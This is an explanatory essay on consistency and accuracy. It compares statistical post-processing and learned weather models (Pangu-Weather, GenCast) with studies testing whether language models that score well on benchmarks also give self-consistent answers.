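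The developers reduced these conflicts by giving related equations the same predictors. Least squares then preserves any linear relation between the quantities. For example, the forecast probabilities of clear, scattered, broken and overcast skies always add up to 100%. But an individual probability can be negative or exceed 100%, because a straight line fitted to past cases can go outside the possible range in unusual cases. The forecast difference between temperature and dew point can be negative for the same reason. A true conditional mean of that difference could not be negative, because it averages values that are never negative.

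A program corrected the remaining conflicts with simple rules. If the dew point was above the temperature, it set both to their average. If the temperature at some hour was above the day's maximum, it raised the maximum to match. These rules make the forecasts physically possible, but not necessarily accurate. For example, a temperature of 10°C with a dew point of 11°C becomes 10.5°C for both, which describes saturated air whether or not fog is likely.

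Many conflicts remained. Dallavalle and colleagues note that the system could forecast snow as the precipitation type on a day with a maximum in the mid-50s Fahrenheit, about 13°C. They applied only checks they were reasonably confident would not make the forecasts worse, and left users to resolve other contradictions.

### Putting corrected ensembles back together

Correcting an ensemble one variable and one place at a time creates a similar problem. The corrected values may have the right range at each place, but the correction may not specify which of them belong together. Two later methods, the Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling, solve this by rearranging the values. A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies on its own.

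Suppose a correction gives three equally likely amounts of rain for valley A (0, 5 and 20 mm) and three for valley B (2, 10 and 30 mm). Ensemble copula coupling puts them in the same order as the raw ensemble:

| Member | Raw rain in A and B (mm) | Rank in A and B | Corrected rain in A and B (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 12 | Highest, highest | 20 and 30 |
| 2 | 1 and 6 | Lowest, middle | 0 and 10 |
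| 3 | 4 and 3 | Middle, lowest | 5 and 2 |

The Schaake shuffle works the same way but takes the ranks from weather observed on past dates, usually from the same time of year. Both methods leave the set of values in each valley unchanged, so each valley's CRPS stays the same, but the forecast chance of heavy rain in both valleys at once can change.

Neither method applies a physical law. Ensemble copula coupling takes the relationships between places and variables from the numerical model, so it works only as well as that model represents them. If it used a learned ensemble with random noise at small scales, it would copy the order of the noise. The Schaake shuffle avoids this but assumes that the relationships are the same today as they were on the chosen dates. With either method, a member's corrected dew point could exceed its temperature.

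### Are learned models a form of post-processing?

Bonavita argues that Pangu-Weather is a forecasting tool that minimises average error, rather than a general simulator of the atmosphere. He considers this effectively the same aim as modern multivariate post-processing, which corrects many variables together after a numerical forecast is complete. A learned model has the advantage that it starts directly from the analysis, so it can run without waiting for the numerical forecast.

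MOS and Pangu-Weather both use regression on past data, and both lose variance and miss extremes. Pangu-Weather is more like the original MOS than modern multivariate methods, because its training scores each value separately, while those methods are designed to restore the relationships between variables. Learned ensembles are closer to the modern methods because they forecast a range of complete weather states.

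The larger difference is that a learned model has to predict how the weather develops, while MOS takes this from a numerical model. MOS can correct the numerical model's usual biases, but Carroll cautions that it cannot correct a forecast in which the weather develops wrongly. If the numerical model puts a storm on the wrong coast, MOS forecasts the local weather for that wrong track. The best learned models predict a storm's movement about as well as the IFS.

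Earlier attempts to forecast by regression without a numerical model were much less successful. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Travelers Research Center tried to predict cloud height and visibility from current and past observations. According to Glahn, after the first hour or two this approach could not compete well with methods that used winds or dynamics to move the weather along. This work is a closer precedent for learned models than MOS is, so the success of learned models at ten days is a departure from the earlier record.

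According to NOAA, MOS does not correct systematic errors that depend on the weather situation, but Bonavita thinks that learned models probably correct such errors in the IFS well. This is plausible because observations repeatedly pull ERA5 back towards the real weather, so a network trained on ERA5 can learn where the IFS tends to go wrong.

The numerical model never uses the MOS forecasts, so an impossible dew point affects only that station's forecast. But in a learned model, an error in one variable can spread to others at every later step.

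Recent practice also separates forecasting from correction. AIFS-TC corrects the storm intensities that AIFS forecasts, much as MOS corrects a numerical model's output, so AIFS here takes the place of the numerical model.

### Did users need physics in the final forecast?

For many purposes, people using a forecast did not need its last step to be based on physics. In January 1972, model output statistics (MOS) forecasts of the chance of rain replaced a national product that human forecasters had made by judgement. People deciding whether to carry an umbrella needed a reliable probability for their own town, and it did not matter to them that the last step was a regression.

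But MOS forecasts still relied on physics at an earlier stage. Klein's test shows how much accuracy a regression can lose when the weather maps it uses are poor. MOS also went to professional forecasters, who could examine the numerical forecast themselves. Carroll advised them to be wary of MOS whenever they suspected the numerical model was wrong.

Other users did need the values to be consistent with each other. The Schaake shuffle came from hydrology, where a river model may need rain and temperature across a whole basin. If each value is plausible but the combination is not, the model can put rain on the wrong tributaries or melt snow on the wrong day.

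## Do language models that score well also pass consistency tests?

A language model's answers, like the station forecasts from MOS, can each look plausible and still contradict one another. A language model is accurate if its answers are right or its probabilities are close to the true chances. It is consistent if its answers agree with one another or with a rule they should all follow. Consistency can be tested without knowing the right answers, just as a forecast's winds can be checked against its pressures without knowing the actual weather.

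### One event and its negation

Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 80%. Each of three models estimates the chance of rain in one conversation and the chance of a dry day in another. The last column gives the expected Brier score (lower is better).

| Model | Rain | Dry | Sum | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 25% | 110% | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0.52 |

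Model A is the most accurate, although its answers contradict each other. Model B could pass this test for any event by always answering 50%. Model C's answers are consistent but badly wrong.

Accuracy and consistency are still connected, because the true chances always add up to 100%. If a model's two answers add up to 140%, at least one of them must be 20 points or more too high. Failing the test therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one, while passing it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

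### Valid turns on an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that predict the next turn of a taxi ride had learned the street map, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They used real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers from scratch on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

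The networks did very well on the usual tests. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The next turn they ranked highest was nearly always legal.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. The team gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

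They therefore compared longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that reach different places. Some continuations are valid from one place but not the other, and the test measures how many of these the network also accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. In a third test, the team replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, like detours, and checked whether it still completed a valid route.

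| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-path set average about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the network trained on shortest paths failed on nearly every trip with a detour. The network trained on random walks did far better, and its training data included many more unusual routes. Results for the board game Othello were similar. A network trained on synthetic games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

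The team also drew the map implied by routes from the random-walk network. They added a false street only when no real one could account for a turn. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because the team added random errors to accurate routes at the same rate and got a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

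*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes the conclusion that this network had no proper map. It found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the network and, by intervening on that map, showed that the network uses it to navigate. A map drawn from a network's routes cannot show whether the internal map is wrong or the network loses track of its position on a correct one. This finding concerns the random-walk network, the best of the three, so the others may still lack a good map. The finding also doesn't change how reliably the network navigates.

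The training objective also affects the result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test with several objectives. The best compression score, 0.71, came from a network that was also trained to predict its own next internal state. The two studies define the score slightly differently, so 0.71 may not be strictly comparable with 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on eight large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave complete information. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. Its score on this test, called compression, was only 0.21, and the highest of the eight was 0.53.

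### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A stricter test is whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

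Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network to output forces, giving it the correct values for 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was Newton's law. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

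That comparison was slightly uneven because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not infer the mass from positions alone. The team partly compensated by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Mass cannot explain the failure in our own solar system, though, because the team rescaled each planet's forces there to a maximum of 1.

#### Why the network missed the law

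Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received its data. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are close together in space. Even after training, the best linear estimate of position from the network's internal representation explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

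Liu and colleagues then trained networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, with positions given as continuous coordinates. They added noise to the input positions during training, which made the networks better at recovering from their own errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity the team could recover from each network's internal state.

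| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the orbit's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A short calculation helps explain the difference. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, then for a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

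A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because noise affected them less.

A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned another correct rule that predicts orbits but doesn't give forces. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside their networks but did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their two-position network would pass it.

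Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and the correct force values for ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so a model that could state Newton's law might still have failed to recognize that it applied.

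### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply concepts they define correctly. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. If language models make other kinds of mistake, they can answer those questions correctly and still misapply the concept. The team calls this a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages.

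"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples to fit or break the definition. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

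When models had defined a concept correctly, their overall error rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The team doubled the classification rate so that random guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 28% of examples.

To test whether the models' misunderstandings were consistent, the team asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether the text was an example. On an inconsistency scale where 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, while o3-mini scored only 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

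The reasoning models did much worse on a longer test. Each model answered a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers into which it had deliberately put a small mistake. About 31% of all grades differed from what they should have been, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because it misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But a slip in answering, in inserting the mistake or in grading can produce a wrong grade, so the figure is a lower bound on errors somewhere in the process, not necessarily on misunderstandings of the concept.

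#### Criticism of the test

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline, which makes it hard to tell how many of the errors come from difficult examples. Some of the psychology examples were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled, and people who can define a bias may still disagree about whether a post shows it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this concern only with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. The reviewer doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

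The review also reproduces a results table in which all three overall rates are half as large (0.28, 0.20 and 0.20). The table's classification rate matches the rate before doubling. But the paper describes doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, which doesn't obviously apply to writing or editing, so the size of those two rates is uncertain.

Another objection is that a definition alone is too easy a test, even for people. The team also tried requiring several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, but this only modestly improved the models' success on further examples.

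### Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

The studies above found good scores alongside poor consistency but did not measure whether the two usually go together. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured this for forecasts of real events. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they made sets of logically related questions, asked the model each question separately, and checked the answers against ten rules of probability.

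To put every rule on the same scale, they calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities in a standard kind of automated market. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

This measure is zero when $p+q=1$. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which the team set as the threshold for failing. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give about 0.06 because the measure weights errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

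The forecasters combined different prompts with models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 models. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Errors on MMLU correlated slightly less with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
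|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Negation may be a poor guide because it is easy to satisfy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules, including negation. It fails the rule in the first row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it also fails the three-event version of that rule. Those two rules had the highest correlations on both sets of questions.

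These results are evidence that consistency and accuracy are related. But they come from a small number of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may simply do better on both.

The team wrote a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit a chosen consistency rule. The forecasts then followed that rule more closely, but neither their accuracy nor their agreement with other rules reliably improved. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%, and a model gives 80% for rain and 30% for a dry day. The two should add up to 100%, so splitting the excess equally gives 75% and 25%. This halves the total squared error, but the rain forecast, which was correct, is now five percentage points too low.

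### Results from 2026

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. Current models do much better on rules this simple. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models with 1,590 prompts each and found that almost all of the models passed basic checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1.

The main test used the law of total probability,

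$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

where $z$ is a hidden cause that the model has to infer from records in the prompt. Suppose a model puts the chance that a machine is faulty at 30%, and the chance of an alarm at 90% if it is faulty and 10% if it isn't. The model's overall probability of an alarm should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For a probability near 50%, that is about two and three percentage points. Longer reasoning did not predict better results. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

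Those problems were synthetic and had exact answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead tested forecasts for events based on stock returns, and found substantial inconsistency. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 110%, someone can sell it a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, collect $1.10 in total, and pay out only $1. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit over many related events at once. The profit grew as the logical relations between the events became richer. Some growth is to be expected, because each relation gives the bettor another way to combine bets. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the profit tenfold.

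Language models have therefore largely stopped failing on simple rules, at least in synthetic problems, but they are still inconsistent across many related forecasts. There seems to be no published repeat of the Potemkin benchmark on 2026 models, so whether they still misapply concepts they can define is unknown. The results from the seating puzzles and the force predictions describe models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers trained the taxi and orbit networks from scratch on a single kind of data, so those results don't describe newer language models and aren't made out of date by them.

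### What a failed test leaves open

A model can fail a consistency test because it lacks the relevant knowledge, fails to apply it, reacts to the wording of the prompt, or gives answers that vary at random.

Random variation is the easiest explanation to check, by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model's answers to a question and its negation each average 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about seven points, and it misses 100% by more than ten points about 16% of the time. For random variation alone to produce o1-mini's 58% failure rate at probabilities near 50%, each answer would need a standard deviation of about 13 points.

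Wording is harder to rule out as a cause, because a question and its negation always use different words. A paraphrase check helps by measuring how often a model changes its answer when the question is reworded but keeps its meaning. On the website questions, o1-mini failed this check 56% of the time, almost as often as it failed negation, so much of its apparent trouble with negation could come from wording and random variation. Potash puts some questions in three wordings to separate inconsistency that persists across all three from the effect of rewording.

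It may be necessary to look inside a network to tell whether it lacks knowledge or fails to apply it. The random-walk taxi network has an internal map, which suggests that the network failed to apply what it had learned. The Potemkin study uses only behaviour and treats a correct definition as evidence of knowledge, but a model may be able to reproduce a textbook definition without having learned anything it could use to classify examples.

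Liu and colleagues found only a rough record of position inside the orbit network, which makes it the best candidate for missing knowledge. The evidence is not conclusive, because they searched with a linear formula and acknowledge that the network could store position in a nonlinear form that such a search would miss.

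## What does the weather case show about inferring understanding from benchmark scores?

Learned weather models and language models can both score well on benchmarks and still contradict themselves. This similarity suggests an argument from one to the other:

1. Learned weather models get the best accuracy scores.
2. Some of their forecasts break relations that a model of the atmosphere would respect.
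3. So high accuracy does not establish that a network has a model of the atmosphere.
4. Language benchmarks also measure accuracy.
5. So high scores on them do not establish understanding either.

Here, a model of the atmosphere means a network's internal representation of how winds, pressures and temperatures affect one another over time. A network could instead rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives good answers on cases like those in the test without representing these interactions.

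Learned models are more accurate on average in ordinary weather, but ECMWF's numerical model did better in a study of record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. The study counted about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records in 2020 alone. Wessel and colleagues object that blurring may explain part of the learned models' deficit.

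### Would a perfect forecaster also blur?

A more serious objection to the claim that forecasts break physical relations is that the faults follow from the task the developers set. Even a forecaster who knew every law of the atmosphere and could calculate without limit would have to start from the same imperfect analysis as everyone else. To minimize the expected squared error of a ten-day forecast, she would run a vast number of forecasts and average them. Her map would be smooth, with weak storms and sluggish vertical motion. Critics have held all these faults against learned models, but the faults don't show that the network is ignorant of the atmosphere.

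The objection covers the best-known faults but not all of them:

| Fault | Would the perfect forecaster's average have it? |
|---|---|
| Smooth maps and weak storms at long lead times | Yes |
| Ageostrophic winds and vertical motion too weak | Yes |
| Wind speeds too low | Yes |
| Pangu-Weather's loss of small-scale energy on day one | No, unless ECMWF's ensemble badly underestimates early uncertainty |
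| FuXi's large mismatch between wind and pressure | No |
| Changes in the mass of dry air | No |
| GraphCast's geopotential getting worse when given correct temperatures | Probably not |

The last four faults don't prove that a network has no model of the atmosphere. A forecast can be sound at large scales and still have noise between neighbouring grid points, as happened with Bris. Numerical models also break some physical relations. The IFS, for example, gradually loses water, and nobody concludes from this that it has no model of the atmosphere.

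The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Some learned models break physical relations in ways that averaging cannot explain, which suggests that any dynamics they have learned are incomplete or imprecise. Bonavita also leaves open whether blurring, which reduces variability, is a major reason for the models' high scores or only one contributing factor.

### Learned dynamics in a model that blurs

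A better test for a model of the atmosphere would use situations where averaging matters little. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) reports four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, the same network that loses small-scale energy and has weak vertical motion.

They started from the average state of the atmosphere in one season, $\bar{x}$. Pangu-Weather would normally move away from this state, so they subtracted that movement at every step:

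$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f$$

Here $N$ is the network and $f$ is an optional push, such as steady heating. Without a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar{x}$, so any change must come from what the researchers add. The average state is also smoother than any single day in the training data, which makes it harder for the network to succeed by matching a memorized day.

Hakim and Masanam expected the network to fail by letting a local disturbance affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in its training prevented this. In all four experiments, the effects instead spread outwards from the disturbance.

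#### A dip with no wind

The hardest experiment lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m over the north-west Pacific and left everything else unchanged. This state is badly out of balance, because a dip that deep should have winds circling it.

| Time | Depth of the dip | Added wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, still inwards but turning clockwise |
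| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

Physics predicts this sequence. The pressure force first pushes air towards the low, and then the Coriolis force turns it until the two forces nearly balance. Hakim and Masanam compare the timing with a Foucault pendulum, which takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn at 40° latitude. Freely moving air turns twice as fast, so six hours is reasonable.

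Pangu-Weather went through the intermediate stages before producing circling winds, although balanced states dominate its training data outside the tropics. A network that had learned only that low heights go with circling winds could have produced those winds immediately. The team used Pangu-Weather's separate networks for steps of one, three and six hours, and their forecasts formed a single consistent sequence. When the team put the dip on the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the air flowed straight towards the low and turned more slowly.

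#### Storms and tropical heating

In the hurricane experiment, the team placed low-pressure systems of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic in average summer conditions. Systems weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones intensified rapidly and took more northerly tracks, as real storms do. When the team removed all water vapour from a run that had produced a strong storm, the storm decayed.

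The result without water vapour is less convincing than the others. A completely dry atmosphere is so unlike the training data that the network might weaken any storm in it. Drying out a mid-latitude winter storm, which depends less on moisture, would help rule this out.

In another experiment, a dip in the 500 hPa surface over the winter Pacific produced a surface storm to its east, and the two lined up vertically by day four, as they do in mature storms. Smaller storms resembling polar lows also formed, but not in summer conditions. In the last experiment, steady tropical heating of 0.1 K a day produced the textbook wind pattern nearby and sent waves into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres.

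#### How strong is this evidence?

Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather has encoded realistic physics. But they chose the experiments subjectively and compared the results with published theory and observations instead of running the same experiments on a numerical model. They claim "qualitative, if not quantitative" agreement.

Their results are compatible with Pangu-Weather's failures elsewhere. The disturbances extended over thousands of kilometres, while the missing energy is mainly at much smaller scales. The disturbances were also far larger than the tiny ones Selz and Craig used to test for the butterfly effect. The network seems to have learned large-scale dynamics well but small-scale dynamics poorly.

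Other results suggest that the models learn dynamics. In the four generative ensembles that Chen and colleagues tested, the differences between members shifted towards larger scales with time, as theory predicts. Lerner and Cerf report that a network trained without any Atlantic hurricanes could forecast them if its training data included Pacific ones, so it had not just memorised regional weather. Craig, in *The physics of AI weather models*, tentatively suggests that learned models share one underlying description of reality, because their forecast skill is correlated and their internal representations are similar. This evidence is weaker because networks trained on the same reanalysis could also share its errors.

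High accuracy does not guarantee that a system has a model of the atmosphere. But Pangu-Weather is a poor example of accuracy without such a model, because it appears to have a partial one that works better at some scales than at others.

### What does a good score confirm?

Meteorologists disagree about how much a partial model matters. *Machine learning and physics in weather forecasting*, by Thorpe and Pappenberger, discusses whether learned models discover physical principles or only mimic their effects. Alan Thorpe, a former head of ECMWF, doubts that the training data contain enough information for a model to discover these principles, because the atmosphere is so complex and observations are so sparse. One reply is that the ERA5 training data reflect the physics of the numerical model used to produce them as well as observations.

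Thorpe wants forecasts to satisfy the laws of physics and considers tests of physical consistency more discriminating than RMSE or CRPS. Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's deputy head, replies that many users may not notice or care about consistency and asks whether forecasts could be accurate enough without it.

The philosopher Wendy Parker offers a way to settle such disputes case by case. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that a good fit with observations does not confirm a model as a whole. Scientific models usually contain assumptions their makers know to be false, and general confidence in a model can lead people to trust results the model cannot support. She proposes testing more narrowly whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In one version, this means that a given kind of user, working in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose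 with the model.

By this standard, a year of low errors at 500 hPa is direct evidence that a model is adequate for forecasting large-scale flow. It is only indirect evidence about forecasting a typhoon's peak wind, and other tests show that Pangu-Weather is inadequate for that. Likewise, a language model's exam score is direct evidence of how well it answers similar questions, but only indirect evidence of how well it would advise a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

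Physical consistency can still matter on Parker's account, because a purpose can include being right for roughly the right reasons. A forecaster who has to extend a model to new conditions may need that. A good overall result can also hide errors that cancel, as with GraphCast's total energy.

### How much should a score change someone's mind?

Evidence can support a conclusion without establishing it. Bayes' rule measures how much, by comparing how likely a result would be under each explanation:

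$$\frac{P(\text{model}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{model})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{model})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds someone gave to a real model before seeing the result. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds.

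| Result | Chance with a real model | Chance with a shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Low score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Passes consistency test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| Fails consistency test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |

Passing the consistency test is stronger evidence of a real model than a high score is, because a shortcut rarely passes, even though a real model is slightly less likely to pass than to score high. If the two results are independent given each explanation, a high score and a pass give odds of 12 to 1 (92%) in favor of a real model, while a high score and a fail give odds of 1 to 3 (25%).

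Parker mentions another approach to evidence, associated with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which we check whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, roughly one it would probably have failed if it were false. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion here, because the consistency test is severe and the benchmark is not.

These likelihood ratios can change greatly with circumstances. By day five, a network trained on squared error will lose small-scale energy whether it has a real model or a shortcut. If the chance of that loss is 0.95 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the loss is no evidence for either, as the blurring objection holds. If developers train a network to pass a particular consistency test, a shortcut's chance of passing might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, which would lower the ratio from 8 to 1.3.

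Repeating similar benchmarks may add little evidence. Ten independent high scores would multiply the odds by about 58, but if one shortcut works on all ten, they provide little more evidence than a single score.

A score can also be much stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.5. Before learned weather models, regression forecasts made without a numerical model lost their value within hours. Someone who concluded from this that a shortcut had only a 5% chance of matching the IFS at day five would calculate a ratio of 0.9 to 0.05, or 18. People who agree about a network's scores can therefore disagree about what it has learned because they disagree about how well a shortcut can score.

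### Do language benchmarks measure the same thing?

Language benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, but they reward different behaviour from weather scores. Weather scores such as RMSE give credit for being close, so hedging can improve a model's score. A multiple-choice question usually gives no credit for a near miss, so a model that gives three answers chances of 40%, 30% and 30% does best by always choosing the first. Its wrong guesses then look as definite as its right answers.

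Some language tasks also test consistency indirectly. A computer program passes its tests only if its parts work together, whereas a weather forecast gets credit for the right wind even if that wind contradicts the forecast's pressure field. A high score on long programming tasks could therefore be stronger evidence of a real internal model than the same score on exam questions that are unrelated to each other.

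Testing for understanding is also harder in language. Meteorologists have a list of known relations to check, such as geostrophic balance. Logic, probability and arithmetic supply similar rules for language, but there is no equation for checking whether an essay shows an understanding of a poem.

### Language models as ensembles

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token. For each token in the training text, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it and repeats. If a storm is equally likely to hit the east or the west coast, an ideal language model names each coast half the time and never an average of the two.

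A language model's nearest counterpart is a generative ensemble such as GenCast, not a single-forecast model such as Pangu-Weather. The blurring objection therefore doesn't apply to language models, because training to predict an average can't explain why they contradict themselves.

Unlike the CRPS for separate values, a language model's loss also measures how well it predicts relations within a text. Suppose a text has one sentence about rain in each of the two valleys from the earlier example, where either both get rain or neither does. A model that captures this relation has an average loss of 0.69 over the two sentences combined, because it can predict the second sentence with certainty from the first. A model that treats the valleys as independent has a loss of 1.39, and one that always puts rain in exactly one valley has an infinite loss.

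This applies only within one text. Even an ideal language model would name different coasts half the time if asked about the storm in two separate conversations. Comparing those answers is like comparing two members of an ensemble. A consistency test across conversations is fair only if the answer should be the same every time, such as a probability or a definition. The forecasting tests by Paleka and colleagues meet this condition because they ask for probabilities.

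The comparison with ensembles best fits the first stage of language model training. Developers then train most chat models further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so the models no longer simply reproduce the distribution of text.

#### What would correspond to the ensembles' faults?

*Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the GenCast study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, compares the noise in GenCast's winds to hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. It draws the lesson from language models that "fluency is not truth", and adds that a weather forecast can likewise have a plausible amount of small-scale variation without the physics behind it.

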